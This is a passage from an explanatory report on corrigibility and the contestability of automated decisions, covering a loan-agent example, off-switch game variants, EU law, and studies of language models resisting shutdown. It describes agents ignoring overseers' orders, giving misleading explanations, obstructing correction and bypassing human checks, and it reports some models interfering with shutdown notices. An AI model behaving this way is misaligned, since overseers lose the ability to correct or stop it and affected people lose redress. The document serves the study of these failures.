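In this scheme, the contested system itself assesses the applicant's grounds and carries out the redress. Unlike a list of rules, a reward-maximising agent may have a reason to resist being amended. Leofante and colleagues do not work through such a case, so what follows applies the coffee robot's reasoning to their example.

Suppose an agent decides on loans and its reward is the bank's profit. A repaid loan earns 10 and a default loses 40, so approving an applicant has a positive expected value only if she is more than 80% likely to repay. The agent puts this applicant at 75% because of her career break. Approving her is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5 and refusing her is worth 0, so it refuses. She contests the refusal:

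1. The agent explains truthfully that the break lowered its estimate.
2. She gives her grounds: the break was parental leave, and the bank should not hold that against her.
3. The agent takes in the objection, answers her questions and can restate her argument accurately.
4. It then recalculates. Her argument has not altered the estimate of 75%, and the reward function has no term for fairness, so approving her is still worth −2.5. It refuses her again.
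5. A bank officer upholds her complaint and orders the agent to approve the loan. Obeying is worth −2.5 and ignoring the order is worth 0, so the agent ignores it if it can.

The process fails at redress, because this agent would not change its decision even if the applicant were right. Before that stage, she may be unable to tell it from an agent that would.

An agent with a fixed reward can still accept a correction to its facts. If a letter from her employer shows that the break was for training and raises the agent's estimate to 85%, approving her is worth 2.5 and the agent approves. But it has no reason to act on an objection to its goal, and objections to its reasoning or to the whole model will often be of this kind.

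The agent may also have a reason to obstruct. Suppose the officer wants to stop it from counting parental leave, and a thousand similar applicants are waiting. The agent expects the change to reduce its total reward by 2,500, so it would give up nearly that much to prevent it. Its explanations also become suspect, because a misleading explanation has a higher expected reward if a truthful one would make a successful complaint more likely.

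Leofante and colleagues accept that corrigibility can be seen as a way for people to contest a system's decisions, but they call it narrow because it concerns only systems that optimise for reward and have incentives to manipulate users, ignore instructions or disempower others. That is a fair description of most formal models of corrigibility, but not of corrigibility itself, which Soares and colleagues defined by how an agent behaves.

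Corrigibility also does not guarantee that a person can contest a decision, for a reason unrelated to reward. A corrigible agent lets its overseer correct it, but it does not have to explain its decisions to anyone else, and the overseer does not have to give reasons for a correction. If the officer overseeing the agent never reads the applicant's complaint, the refusal will stand even if the agent is fully corrigible.

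Leofante and colleagues cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) for the point about ignored instructions. The only 2016 paper by that group in their reference list is "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", which does not include an off switch. "The Off-Switch Game" would support the point more directly.

### How far a cooperative agent repairs this

None of the work on CIRL or the off-switch game described so far analyses a loan applicant's complaint, so any conclusion about her case is an inference from the models.

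In a CIRL version of the example, H is the loan officer, who acts for the bank, and R is unsure what the bank wants. R gives 90% probability to the bank caring only about profit, which would make approving the applicant worth −2.5. It gives 10% to the bank also wanting to disregard parental leave, which would make approval worth 6. The average is −1.65, so R refuses the loan. The officer then orders R to approve it. If the officer gives the right order 80% of the time, the profit-only explanation has a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the parental-leave explanation has a weight of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that the bank wants to disregard parental leave rises to about 31%, which raises the average value of approval to about 0.12, so R approves the loan.

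This improves on the agent with a fixed reward, because an objection can now change what R believes its objective is. But R still decides how much the objection counts. If R had started with a probability of 2%, the officer's order would have raised it to only about 7.5%. Approving would then be worth −1.86, and R would overrule her. She would have to give three such orders, with independent errors, before R complied. If R had started at zero, no number of orders would be enough. The deference theorem does not guarantee that R will defer to her, because she sometimes errs.

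R treats the officer's order, including any reasons she gives, only as evidence of what the bank wants. A carefully argued order therefore counts for more than a bare "approve" only if R's model of her links careful argument to the bank's wishes. But a challenge to a decision is supposed to succeed because its grounds are good. CIRL also doesn't require R to explain itself. R may have a reason to do so when a better-informed officer would give it better evidence, but that reason disappears once R expects to learn little more from her.

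The greater difficulty is that the applicant is not H. R can learn from her complaint, for instance that the break was for training, but it uses what it learns to serve the bank. Suppose R has correctly learned that the bank cares only about profit. It refuses her, and the officer agrees and leaves R on. R is a perfect assistant by the model's standard, but the applicant gets the same result as she did from the agent with a fixed reward.

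If the applicant took the place of H, the problem would be reversed, and R would serve her interests at the bank's expense. A single reward function can balance their conflicting interests only if someone has already decided how. CIRL leaves such conflicts out because it has only one human. Leofante and colleagues also limit their scheme to two parties, but mention a possible extension in which a regulator and a customer both contest a bank's decision.

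The applicant also differs from H in what she knows. She knows more than R does about her career break but probably much less about lending, whereas H in the original off-switch game knows exactly what the action is worth. (Later versions of the game allow for humans who know less than the agent.)

### Contestability by design

Research on contestable systems distinguishes the overseer from the person affected by a decision. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a design study of AI in public use, quotes a definition in which contestable AI sets up "a procedural relationship between decision subjects and human controllers". The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant, and the controller is someone who can intervene in the system, such as a loan officer. On this view, disputes between them are useful because they show how to improve the system.

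The same study reports the legal scholar Almada's case for "contestability by design". Almada defines contestability as the possibility of human intervention, and argues that people should be able to intervene both while developers are building a system and after it has made a decision. Sarra replies that contestability involves more than intervention. In the off-switch game, for example, H can intervene by pressing a button, but nobody has to answer an objection.

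*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to an Australian discussion paper on AI ethics and found that most respondents saw contestation as an appeal after a decision rather than a feature that designers build in. Respondents wanted people to be told when a decision had been made and given an explanation they could use to contest it. They also asked policymakers to settle what people may contest.

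Some parts of a system are much harder to change than others. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), which reports the views of designers and developers, suggests letting users override a system's recommendations or register their disagreement with a decision. It warns that a system's initial assumptions and design decisions may be hard to revise if the people affected contest them. An agent's reward function is one such assumption. A bank might reverse one refusal in a minute but need months to retrain the agent that issued it, even if the agent did nothing to resist.

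*Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) treats the right to contest a decision as a right of its own, comparable to appealing to a court or challenging an election result. It proposes that every contestable automated system should come with a formal specification that unambiguously states the constraints each part of the system must meet. If a bank's specification prohibited counting parental leave as a break, a reviewer could check a refusal against it without relying on the agent's opinion of the complaint. In CIRL, R's own estimate is the only standard. A specification also has a weakness, because someone has to think of parental leave before they can write the constraint.

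Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, argue that the design of a contestation process matters because it affects how fair people think a decision is and how satisfied they are. But an agent that explains politely and changes nothing might score well on both. Counting how many well-founded objections led to a changed decision would be a better test of redress.

Checklists can miss the problem in a similar way. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) list 245 questions for assessing AI risks in *Responsible AI Question Bank*, organised under principles that include contestability. They acknowledge that yes-or-no questions can encourage box-ticking and want evidence to support each answer. A lender could truthfully answer that applicants can appeal, even if no appeal had ever succeeded.

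### The right to contest in European data protection law

Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given the loan applicant a claim that does not depend on what the agent expects to gain. According to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Article 22 covers decisions that a system makes without human intervention and that have legal or otherwise significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, they are necessary for a contract with her, or a law authorises them.

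Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract to make an automated decision about a person, Article 22(3) of the GDPR (*Chapter III Rights of the data subject*) requires it to provide at least the right to obtain human intervention, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". These three safeguards cover grounds and interaction, and human intervention opens a route to redress. The paragraph does not include a right to an explanation, although other articles give people a right to information about the logic involved.

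The law requires that someone be able to act on the applicant's objection, though it does not guarantee that the objection will succeed. The PANELFIT guidelines on data protection, citing advice from Europe's data protection authorities, state that the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision. The reviewer should also assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. If the agent ignores an officer's orders, the officer may lack the capability to change the decision despite having the authority.

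The legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that Article 22 does not apply if a person can review the machine's result on its merits, can change it, and actually uses that power. If a careful bank officer refuses an applicant, the applicant therefore has no right under this article to contest the refusal. By the same reasoning, a bank should not escape the article by appointing an officer whose corrections have no effect, because the agent would still be deciding alone.

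In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, lists the structure of Article 22 among the core elements that the proposal would have altered. It welcomes a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, that appeared to drop the change. The Council's explanatory note of April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the compromise text keeps the prohibition, its limited exceptions and its character as a right.

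The note describes one relaxation, which would let a bank treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This might lead to more automated refusals, but applicants would keep the right to contest them, because the contract exception is one of the two that trigger that right.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks between the institutions could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position. A draft report by two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's June summary, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The GDPR changes were still planned in mid-November, according to the German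 news site netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, so Article 22 remained in force as originally adopted.

### The duty to allow human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The wording of *Article 14* is close to that of the off-switch game. Overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

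An introductory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". These are closer to Carey's hard-coded override than to an incentive to defer. A provider who relied on the incentive alone would struggle to guarantee such constraints, because the incentive shrinks as the agent becomes more confident.

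These duties were not yet binding in late 2026. Lawmakers had amended the Act that summer, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

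The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk rules too demanding, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments were more cosmetic than real and had only given Brussels more time.

The three forms of protection differ in who holds the power to object and in what that power depends on:

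| | Incentive to defer | GDPR Article 22(3) | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can object or intervene | H, whose reward R serves | The person the decision is about | The person assigned to oversee the system |
| Who has to respond | R, if it expects to gain | The organisation responsible for the decision | The provider, who must build in the means |
| Does it weaken as the agent grows more confident? | Yes | No | No |
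| Position in late 2026 | A result about formal models | In force | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, an officer will be able to reverse a loan refusal if the bank's system counts as high-risk. Article 14 does not give the applicant a right to make the officer consider a reversal, but Article 22(3) of the GDPR does when the decision is fully automated.

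A loan applicant's right to contest a decision binds the bank, not the agent, so if the agent ignores an officer's reversal, the bank must still find another way to give her a review that can change the outcome. This may be simple for a loan, since staff can approve the application by hand and pay out the money through a system the agent does not control. The bank loses that option if the agent also controls the payments and customer records.

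## Off-switch games with weaker assumptions, 2022–2026

A bank whose agent ignored a loan officer would benefit if the agent had its own reason to accept her orders. The off-switch game provides one, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this result only for a single decision in which asking H carries no penalty, H knows everything R knows, and her answer reveals what she wants. Later authors relaxed these assumptions one at a time. Some changes only weaken R's incentive to ask, while others can remove it even if H never makes a mistake.

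### Repeated decisions

The 2017 game ends after one decision, so a robot that shuts down gives up only the action it proposed. Suppose instead that the game lasts 100 days and that R can do a or b, each worth a fixed amount per day. On the first day R proposes a, and H, who never errs, presses the switch. R concludes that a is harmful, but it still thinks b is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 a day. Shutting down is worth 0. If R does nothing that day, stays on and proposes b the next day, it has an even chance of 99 days worth 1 each, an average of 49.5. It therefore ignores the order to shut down.

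This failure is milder than bypassing H, because R drops action a and won't take action b unless she approves. But she cannot turn R off to repair it, and R has the reason to stay on that Yudkowsky described, which is to keep learning.

The cause is that H has only two answers, "go ahead" and "off". If she can also say "wait", meaning that R should drop this action but may stay on, she will press the switch only when b is harmful too. R then has nothing to gain by staying on. But this fix works only if she never presses the switch by mistake. Suppose she never approves a harmful action, but presses the switch instead of saying "wait" 5% of the time when b is good. After a press, the weights are 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for b being good and 0.5 for b being harmful, so R gives b a 1 in 21 chance of being good. Staying on to propose b is worth 99/21, or about 4.7, so R stays on.

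Any chance of a mistaken press has this effect, because R loses nothing by staying on in this example. If staying on did harm, as when a robot blocks a railway line, and R knew about it, R would have a reason to shut down.

In most real tasks, an action taken now changes what is possible later. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Overman and Bayati have generalised the off-switch setting to a multi-step Markov game, in which the players' actions move the world from one state to the next.

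### The cost of asking

Questions take up H's time. Suppose R believes an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −20 otherwise. Asking a rational H first has an expected value of 9.9, before subtracting the value of H's time, and acting without asking has an expected value of 9.7. R therefore stops asking once the time a question takes is worth more than 0.2. If R faces 50 such decisions in a week and each question takes time worth 0.5, asking every time uses time worth 25 and prevents an expected loss of only 10. So R never asks, although by its own estimate there is a 40% chance that at least one of the 50 actions will do harm that H would have prevented.

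H could approve the whole week's plan at once, which takes only one question. But a plan with 50 steps is harder to judge than a single action, so she will make more mistakes, and R will have less reason to accept her answer. Asking her about fewer steps at a time makes her answers more reliable but takes more of her time.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* includes a penalty that grows with the length of the human's messages, and it advises people who value the off switch not to penalise messages. A designer who trains an assistant to interrupt its user as little as possible goes against this advice.

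### When R knows something that H does not

In the original game, H knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player see only part of the situation. Garber and colleagues consider this more realistic because the shutdown problem is most worrying with powerful AI systems, which may know much that their overseers do not.

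In their main example, H wants R to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. R has a piece of code that works on only one version, and only R knows whether it is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. R can run the code, drop it or ask H whether to run it, but it can't tell her which type it is. Dropping the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

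| H's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose R always asks. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so H refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. Across the four combinations, the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

R can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Legacy code then averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1. H still refuses modern code on 1.0 and approves it on 2.0, so modern code averages 5/2 = 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, and Garber and colleagues prove that no other pair of policies does as well.

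H is perfectly rational, but when R has legacy code, she always makes the wrong choice. She refuses the code on version 1.0, where it would work, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. Asking her about legacy code is therefore worth −0.5 on average, which is worse than dropping the code. R bypasses her because it has no way to tell her that the code is legacy.

If R could name the type of code, H would approve it only when it matched her version, and the average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. R could then always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that the same is true whenever R can report everything it has observed, or has observed nothing relevant that H does not already know. The original game is an example of the second case. Conversely, if H can tell R everything she has observed, R never needs to defer to her.

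### Better information, fewer questions

These results might suggest that R will ask more often if H knows more or R knows less. Garber and colleagues give counterexamples to both. In a variant of the file game there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| H's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If H sees only the first digit of her version, her best policy is to refuse on both versions that start with 1 and approve on 2.0. R asks about both types, and the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If H sees the full number, she should refuse on 1.0 and approve on the other two. R still asks about type B, but it now runs type A without asking, because if it asked, she would refuse the +1 and approve the −2. The average payoff rises to 8/6, or about 1.33, so H gains from knowing more even though R consults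 her less.

In another example, R fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert and knows which she is. When R can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks her unless there are many. When it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. Giving a machine less information can therefore make it less deferential as well as less useful.

Allowing R to send a few messages can have the same effect. Suppose R may have any of three types of code, H may have any of four versions, and all twelve combinations are equally likely:

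| H's version | Type X | Type Y | Type Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

(This is an example by Garber and colleagues with equally likely types and rescaled payoffs. Their printed figures leave a tie when R has two words, so the entry of 1.5 replaces a 1.)

With no messages, R does best by always asking, and H approves only on version 4. If R can add one of two code words to its question, it should use one word for type X and the other for type Y, and run type Z without asking. If it asked about all three types, Z would share a word with X or Y, and H would not know which of the two she was judging. With three words, R can name every type, so it goes back to always asking.

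| Code words | When R asks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 2.50 |
| Two | Only about types X and Y | 3.29 |
| Three | Always | 3.46 |

Garber and colleagues can make this effect as large as they like. If type Z is very common and they adjust the payoffs to match, an R with two words hardly ever asks. Restricting what H can tell R can also make R ask less often.

In these examples, H knows R's policy and could draw conclusions from the fact that it asks. Garber and colleagues also study an H who ignores this evidence and judges only by what she sees, which they consider a more realistic model of people. Giving this H more information can lower the payoff. In one example, running the code has these values:

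| Situation | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell all three situations apart, she approves only in the first, and the average is 1/3. If she can't tell the first two apart, she approves in both because their average is positive. R then asks only about type A and drops type B, which raises the average to 1/2. An R that could choose what to show her would have an incentive to show her less.

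Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, so H may lose something when R does not ask, even under the best pair of policies, which by definition earns the highest expected payoff. For example, the payoffs in the file game leave out any value H places on being consulted. Garber and colleagues also say it is unclear how often cases like their examples occur in practice.

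### Whether R would value the answer

H's answer can change what R does only if R has a use for it. Neth traces the deference theorem to three premises:

1. R maximises expected utility.
2. R is certain that it will update by conditionalisation, which means revising its probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. R has perfect access to H's actual preferences.

Good's theorem on the value of free information depends on the first two. Some alternative decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do, and designers might want an assistant to share this caution. But an agent that follows such a theory sometimes prefers to avoid free information because it gives extra weight to the risk of being misled.

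Suppose R thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.1 and −20 otherwise, and H gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. Asking her is worth 0.1 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.62, so an ordinary R asks. A risk-averse R could instead start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. If it asks, it gets at least 0 with probability 0.982 and gets 10 with probability 0.098, so asking is worth

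−20 + 20 × 0.982² + 10 × 0.098² ≈ −0.62.

This R switches itself off without asking H, because switching off is worth 0 and H's answer might persuade it to act. If it heard H say "yes", it would assign an 84% probability to the action being good and take it.

The objection is weaker in the off-switch game than in general. If H never errs, deferring gives R the full value of a good action and 0 in place of a bad one. This is always at least as good as acting or switching off, so even a very cautious R has no reason to avoid deferring. If H does err, deferring is still less risky than acting at once, because it replaces some of the best and some of the worst outcomes with 0. A risk-averse R of this kind may switch itself off without deferring, but it won't act at once where an ordinary R would have deferred.

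Neth doubts the second premise partly because exact updating by Bayes' rule is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case, so real systems will at best approximate it. An advanced agent would also recognise that its own updating might malfunction. Neth argues that any chance of a malfunction, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

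In the off-switch game, a chance that R will treat H's "yes" as "no", or the reverse, has the same effect as an equal chance that H errs, so a confident R will defer to H only if that chance is very small. This matters only when R has to interpret the answer, since a fault in R's updating cannot turn H's "no" into a "yes" if her switch cuts the power directly.

The third premise fails if H can give misleading answers, and Neth showed that a confident R may then stop deferring even if her answers are rarely misleading. Neth doubts that designing R to ignore this possibility would work, because an agent needs an accurate model of people for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Neth expects misleading answers partly because people sometimes mislead on purpose. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* proves that H has no incentive to deceive R if her errors are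 not random, but this is because R serves only her, whereas a loan applicant could have a strong incentive to deceive the bank's agent.

If the human's answers can mislead R, whether R defers depends on its prior. The off-switch game appealed to designers because they would not have to specify the correct reward function. Neth argues that they would instead have to specify a suitable prior over reward functions, which is presumably just as hard. Russell and Yudkowsky had agreed that a rule for learning values is easier to write than the values themselves, but that rule includes the prior.

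Neth describes an AI system whose plan to stop climate change would also turn the sky permanently orange. If the system is confident enough in the plan and allows for some error in people's answers, it goes ahead without asking. Such a case might be rare, but the change would be irreversible, and Neth sees no good reason to assume that failures to defer will be rare. Premises strong enough to guarantee deference may not hold for real agents, and weaker premises that apply widely guarantee little. Neth still accepts the broader idea that people should teach AI systems what they want over time instead of giving them a fixed reward function.

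### Preferences learned from choices

In the 2017 game, R starts with a belief about Uₐ, and its designers have to decide where that belief comes from. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, R learns this belief. H sends R a record of her choices between pairs of options, and R fits a statistical model to them, then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with 30 error-prone choices in each. They compared four ways of fitting the model. Three estimated how uncertain R should be about H's utilities, and the fourth gave only a single best estimate of them. R never deferred when it used the single estimate, as the theory predicts for a robot that is certain of its estimate and knows that H sometimes errs. R made similar decisions with the other three methods, so a rough estimate of uncertainty worked nearly as well as a more exact one.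 The researchers compare the single estimate to the output of an ordinary neural network. Their objection to it applies to any model that leaves out uncertainty, so it doesn't apply to a neural network that estimates uncertainty.

In December, the same researchers extended this work in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), where they also ask which action R should propose. One possible rule is to propose whatever H is most likely to approve. Suppose her current option is worth 5, and R knows of two alternatives worth 6 and 9. If R is certain that she would approve either, this rule gives it no reason to prefer the one worth 9. They call the rule "corporate" because it would lead to many more exchanges, which earn more for companies that charge by use. An R that follows the rule asks permission every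 time but may still serve H poorly.

### Options that a person cannot rank

All these models assume that H can rank any two options, but she may be unable to when she cares about several things that conflict. Suppose Alice has to choose between a hotel that scores 8 for location and 2 for quiet, and another that scores 2 for location and 8 for quiet. She may have no settled view of how much quiet matters relative to location. If someone insists on an answer, she has to pick a weight for location, which may vary from one occasion to the next, and give the rest of a total of 1 to quiet. If the weight for location is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, she chooses the first hotel whenever that weight is above 0.5, which is two-thirds of the time.

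If R assumes that Alice has a single utility function, it will conclude from her forced answers that she errs a third of the time, even though she has made no mistake. On average, her weight for location is 0.55, which makes the central hotel worth 5.3 and the quiet one 4.7. If R is certain of these figures, it will book the central hotel without asking because it expects her to make the wrong choice too often.

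Benavoli and colleagues prove this for a similar model. For options x and y with utilities ν₁ and ν₂, the apparent error in her choices is roughly proportional to

|[ν₁(x) − ν₁(y)] − [ν₂(x) − ν₂(y)]|.

For the two hotels, this is |6 − (−6)| = 12. If one hotel scored 8 on both counts and the other scored 2 on both, the value would be |6 − 6| = 0, and she would always give the same answer. She therefore looks least reliable when the options involve a trade-off, which may be when R most needs to consult her.

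The comparisons that developers collect for RLHF often don't allow the answer "I can't rank these". Benavoli and colleagues consider this procedure inherently flawed. They propose accepting such answers and having R learn several utility functions. R then counts one option as better than another only if it scores higher on all of them or, under a second rule, on at least one. They prove that if H is rational, deferring is never dominated, meaning that no other move is better by this standard.

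That is weaker than the original theorem, in which deferring was the only best move for an uncertain R. Suppose Alice has booked the quiet hotel and R is certain of her scores for both hotels. If R asks, she will keep the quiet hotel because the central one is not better on both counts. If R books the central hotel without asking, she gets a better location but less quiet. Neither move dominates the other, so the weaker theorem allows either. Benavoli and colleagues expect R to defer more often when it has several utilities to learn, because it will be more uncertain. A designer who wants R to ask in cases like Alice's would have to add a rule for choosing between undominated moves.

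### Giving shutdown absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues model shutdown using both uncertainty and H's instruction, and they make the value of shutting down depend on that instruction. R should prefer to shut down if H says "shut down" and to stay on if she does not.

R might not learn this pattern from examples. If the data records whether people preferred R to be on or off but not what they had told it, R learns only which preference was more common. R will then try to block shutdown even when someone orders it if people mostly preferred it on, or try to cause shutdown when nobody wants it if they mostly preferred it off. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend building the pattern into R and having R learn only about its tasks.

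A fixed bonus for obedience can become too small, like the coffee robot's fixed reward, and no finite bonus is large enough for an unlimited number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make every obedient plan equally valuable, so R would have no reason to choose a good obedient plan over a bad one.

They instead use a lexicographic ranking. R compares two plans first by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the tasks only if the plans tie. This gives obedience the priority that Nayebi's finite weights provide only when the possible gains are limited. R also obeys however certain it is about H's goals. But as Carey's examples show, people still depend on programmers to implement the ranking correctly.

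Absolute priorities can also make an agent useless. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive for coffee, because any drive carries a small risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for it, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. But their model assumes the instruction always reaches R. If the instruction might get lost, an R that put obedience first could give up any amount of useful work for a slightly more reliable connection.

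### Several agents

A person may use several agents at once, and the value of what one does can depend on what the others do. Agrawal and colleagues study two agents that each choose whether to act, wait for a human's decision or switch off. The result is worth u₁ if only the first acts, u₂ if only the second acts, and f(u₁, u₂) if both act, where f is a composition function. Both agents receive the same payoff as the human, though they may have different beliefs about that payoff. The human knows the true values but is noisily rational.

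An agent is individually corrigible if it is willing to wait when the other agent is switched off. Agrawal and colleagues define corrigibility for the group using Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium where each agent makes a definite choice, waiting is at least as good for each agent as acting or switching off.

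When the values simply add up, individual deference carries over to the group. Suppose the second agent acts. If the first acts too, the total is u₁ + u₂, and if it switches off, the total is u₂. The difference is u₁, the same as when the first agent is alone. It is also the difference that a noisily rational human responds to, so she lets the first agent act with the same probability as before:

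exp((u₁ + u₂)/β) / [exp((u₁ + u₂)/β) + exp(u₂/β)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−u₁/β)).

The first agent therefore gains or loses exactly as much by waiting as it would alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, with additive values, a group of any size is corrigible if and only if each agent is individually corrigible.

It can fail when the actions are worth more together than separately. Suppose one agent can book a flight and the other a hotel, and having both makes the trip worth an extra 3, so the joint value is u₁ + u₂ + 3. Both agents believe that each booking has a mean value of 1 and a standard deviation σ of 2, and β is 1. Each agent would wait if it were alone, because its booking's mean value of 1 is below the single-agent threshold of σ²/(2β) = 2.

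If the flight agent books without asking, the hotel booking adds u₂ + 3, which has a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation. That is above the threshold, so the hotel agent also books without asking, since waiting would lose it about 0.08. The same is true of the flight agent if the hotel agent books without asking, so both doing so is an equilibrium and the group is not corrigible.

Each agent has more to lose from a mistaken refusal because the other has acted, although neither has become more certain about its own booking or begun to doubt the human's judgement. If the extra value were below 1, the mean would stay under the threshold and both acting would not be an equilibrium. For agents closer to the threshold, a smaller extra value would be enough to make it one. Agrawal and colleagues found the same kind of failure with several non-additive functions and describe the additive result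 as "knife-edge, rather than robust". Testing each agent with the other switched off would not reveal the problem, because each would wait.

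## Language models that disregard stop instructions and restrictions, 2025–2026

The agents in these games compare the outcomes they expect from obeying and from carrying on. Nobody has programmed language models to do this, but since 2025 researchers have found that some of them interfere with a shutdown to finish a task, much as the coffee robot does. In 2026, agents built on language models also broke the restrictions of their tests and attacked other organisations' systems.

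### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

The largest study of shutdown comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Thorstad describes the procedure:

1. The model works through a list of maths problems and runs a command to get each one.
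2. Partway through, it receives a notice that the next use of the command will shut it down.
3. If it still manages to answer later problems, the researchers count this as resistance.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models were told to finish the problems and had no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt them.

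When the user's message also included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67% of trials. When they added that this took priority over any other instruction, the rate fell to 2%.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions and comes before the user's message. Under OpenAI's chain of command, the system prompt should carry more weight than the user's message. In the worst case, a model interfered in 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%) despite an explicit instruction not to.

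Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's rate of resisting shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording, which seems to contradict the fall to 2%. The placement of the instruction probably explains the difference, since the 2% was measured with the instruction in the user's message. Chance explains little of it, because a confidence interval as narrow as 96% to 98% requires about a thousand trials.

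In the team's first tests, in mid-2025, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 3 never resisted shutdown, whether or not they were told to allow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when told to allow it, although Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered in the later, larger study.

Thorstad reads most of the results as evidence against widespread resistance, since one of the thirteen models was responsible for most of the problem. He adds that the study tested a single task and that continuing it harmed nobody. The study therefore supports no strong conclusion about catastrophes, but it does show that a plain instruction to allow shutdown does not make every model comply.

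### Why some models kept going

One explanation is that the models had conflicting orders. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google's AI laboratory tested this in 2025 in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, using a similar set-up. Their model had to collect all the problems before it could submit its answers, so a shutdown at the third problem meant that it could not do what the user had asked. They ran 1,000 episodes with Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of five conditions:

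| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown notice and must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down, but only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

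OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 episodes each.

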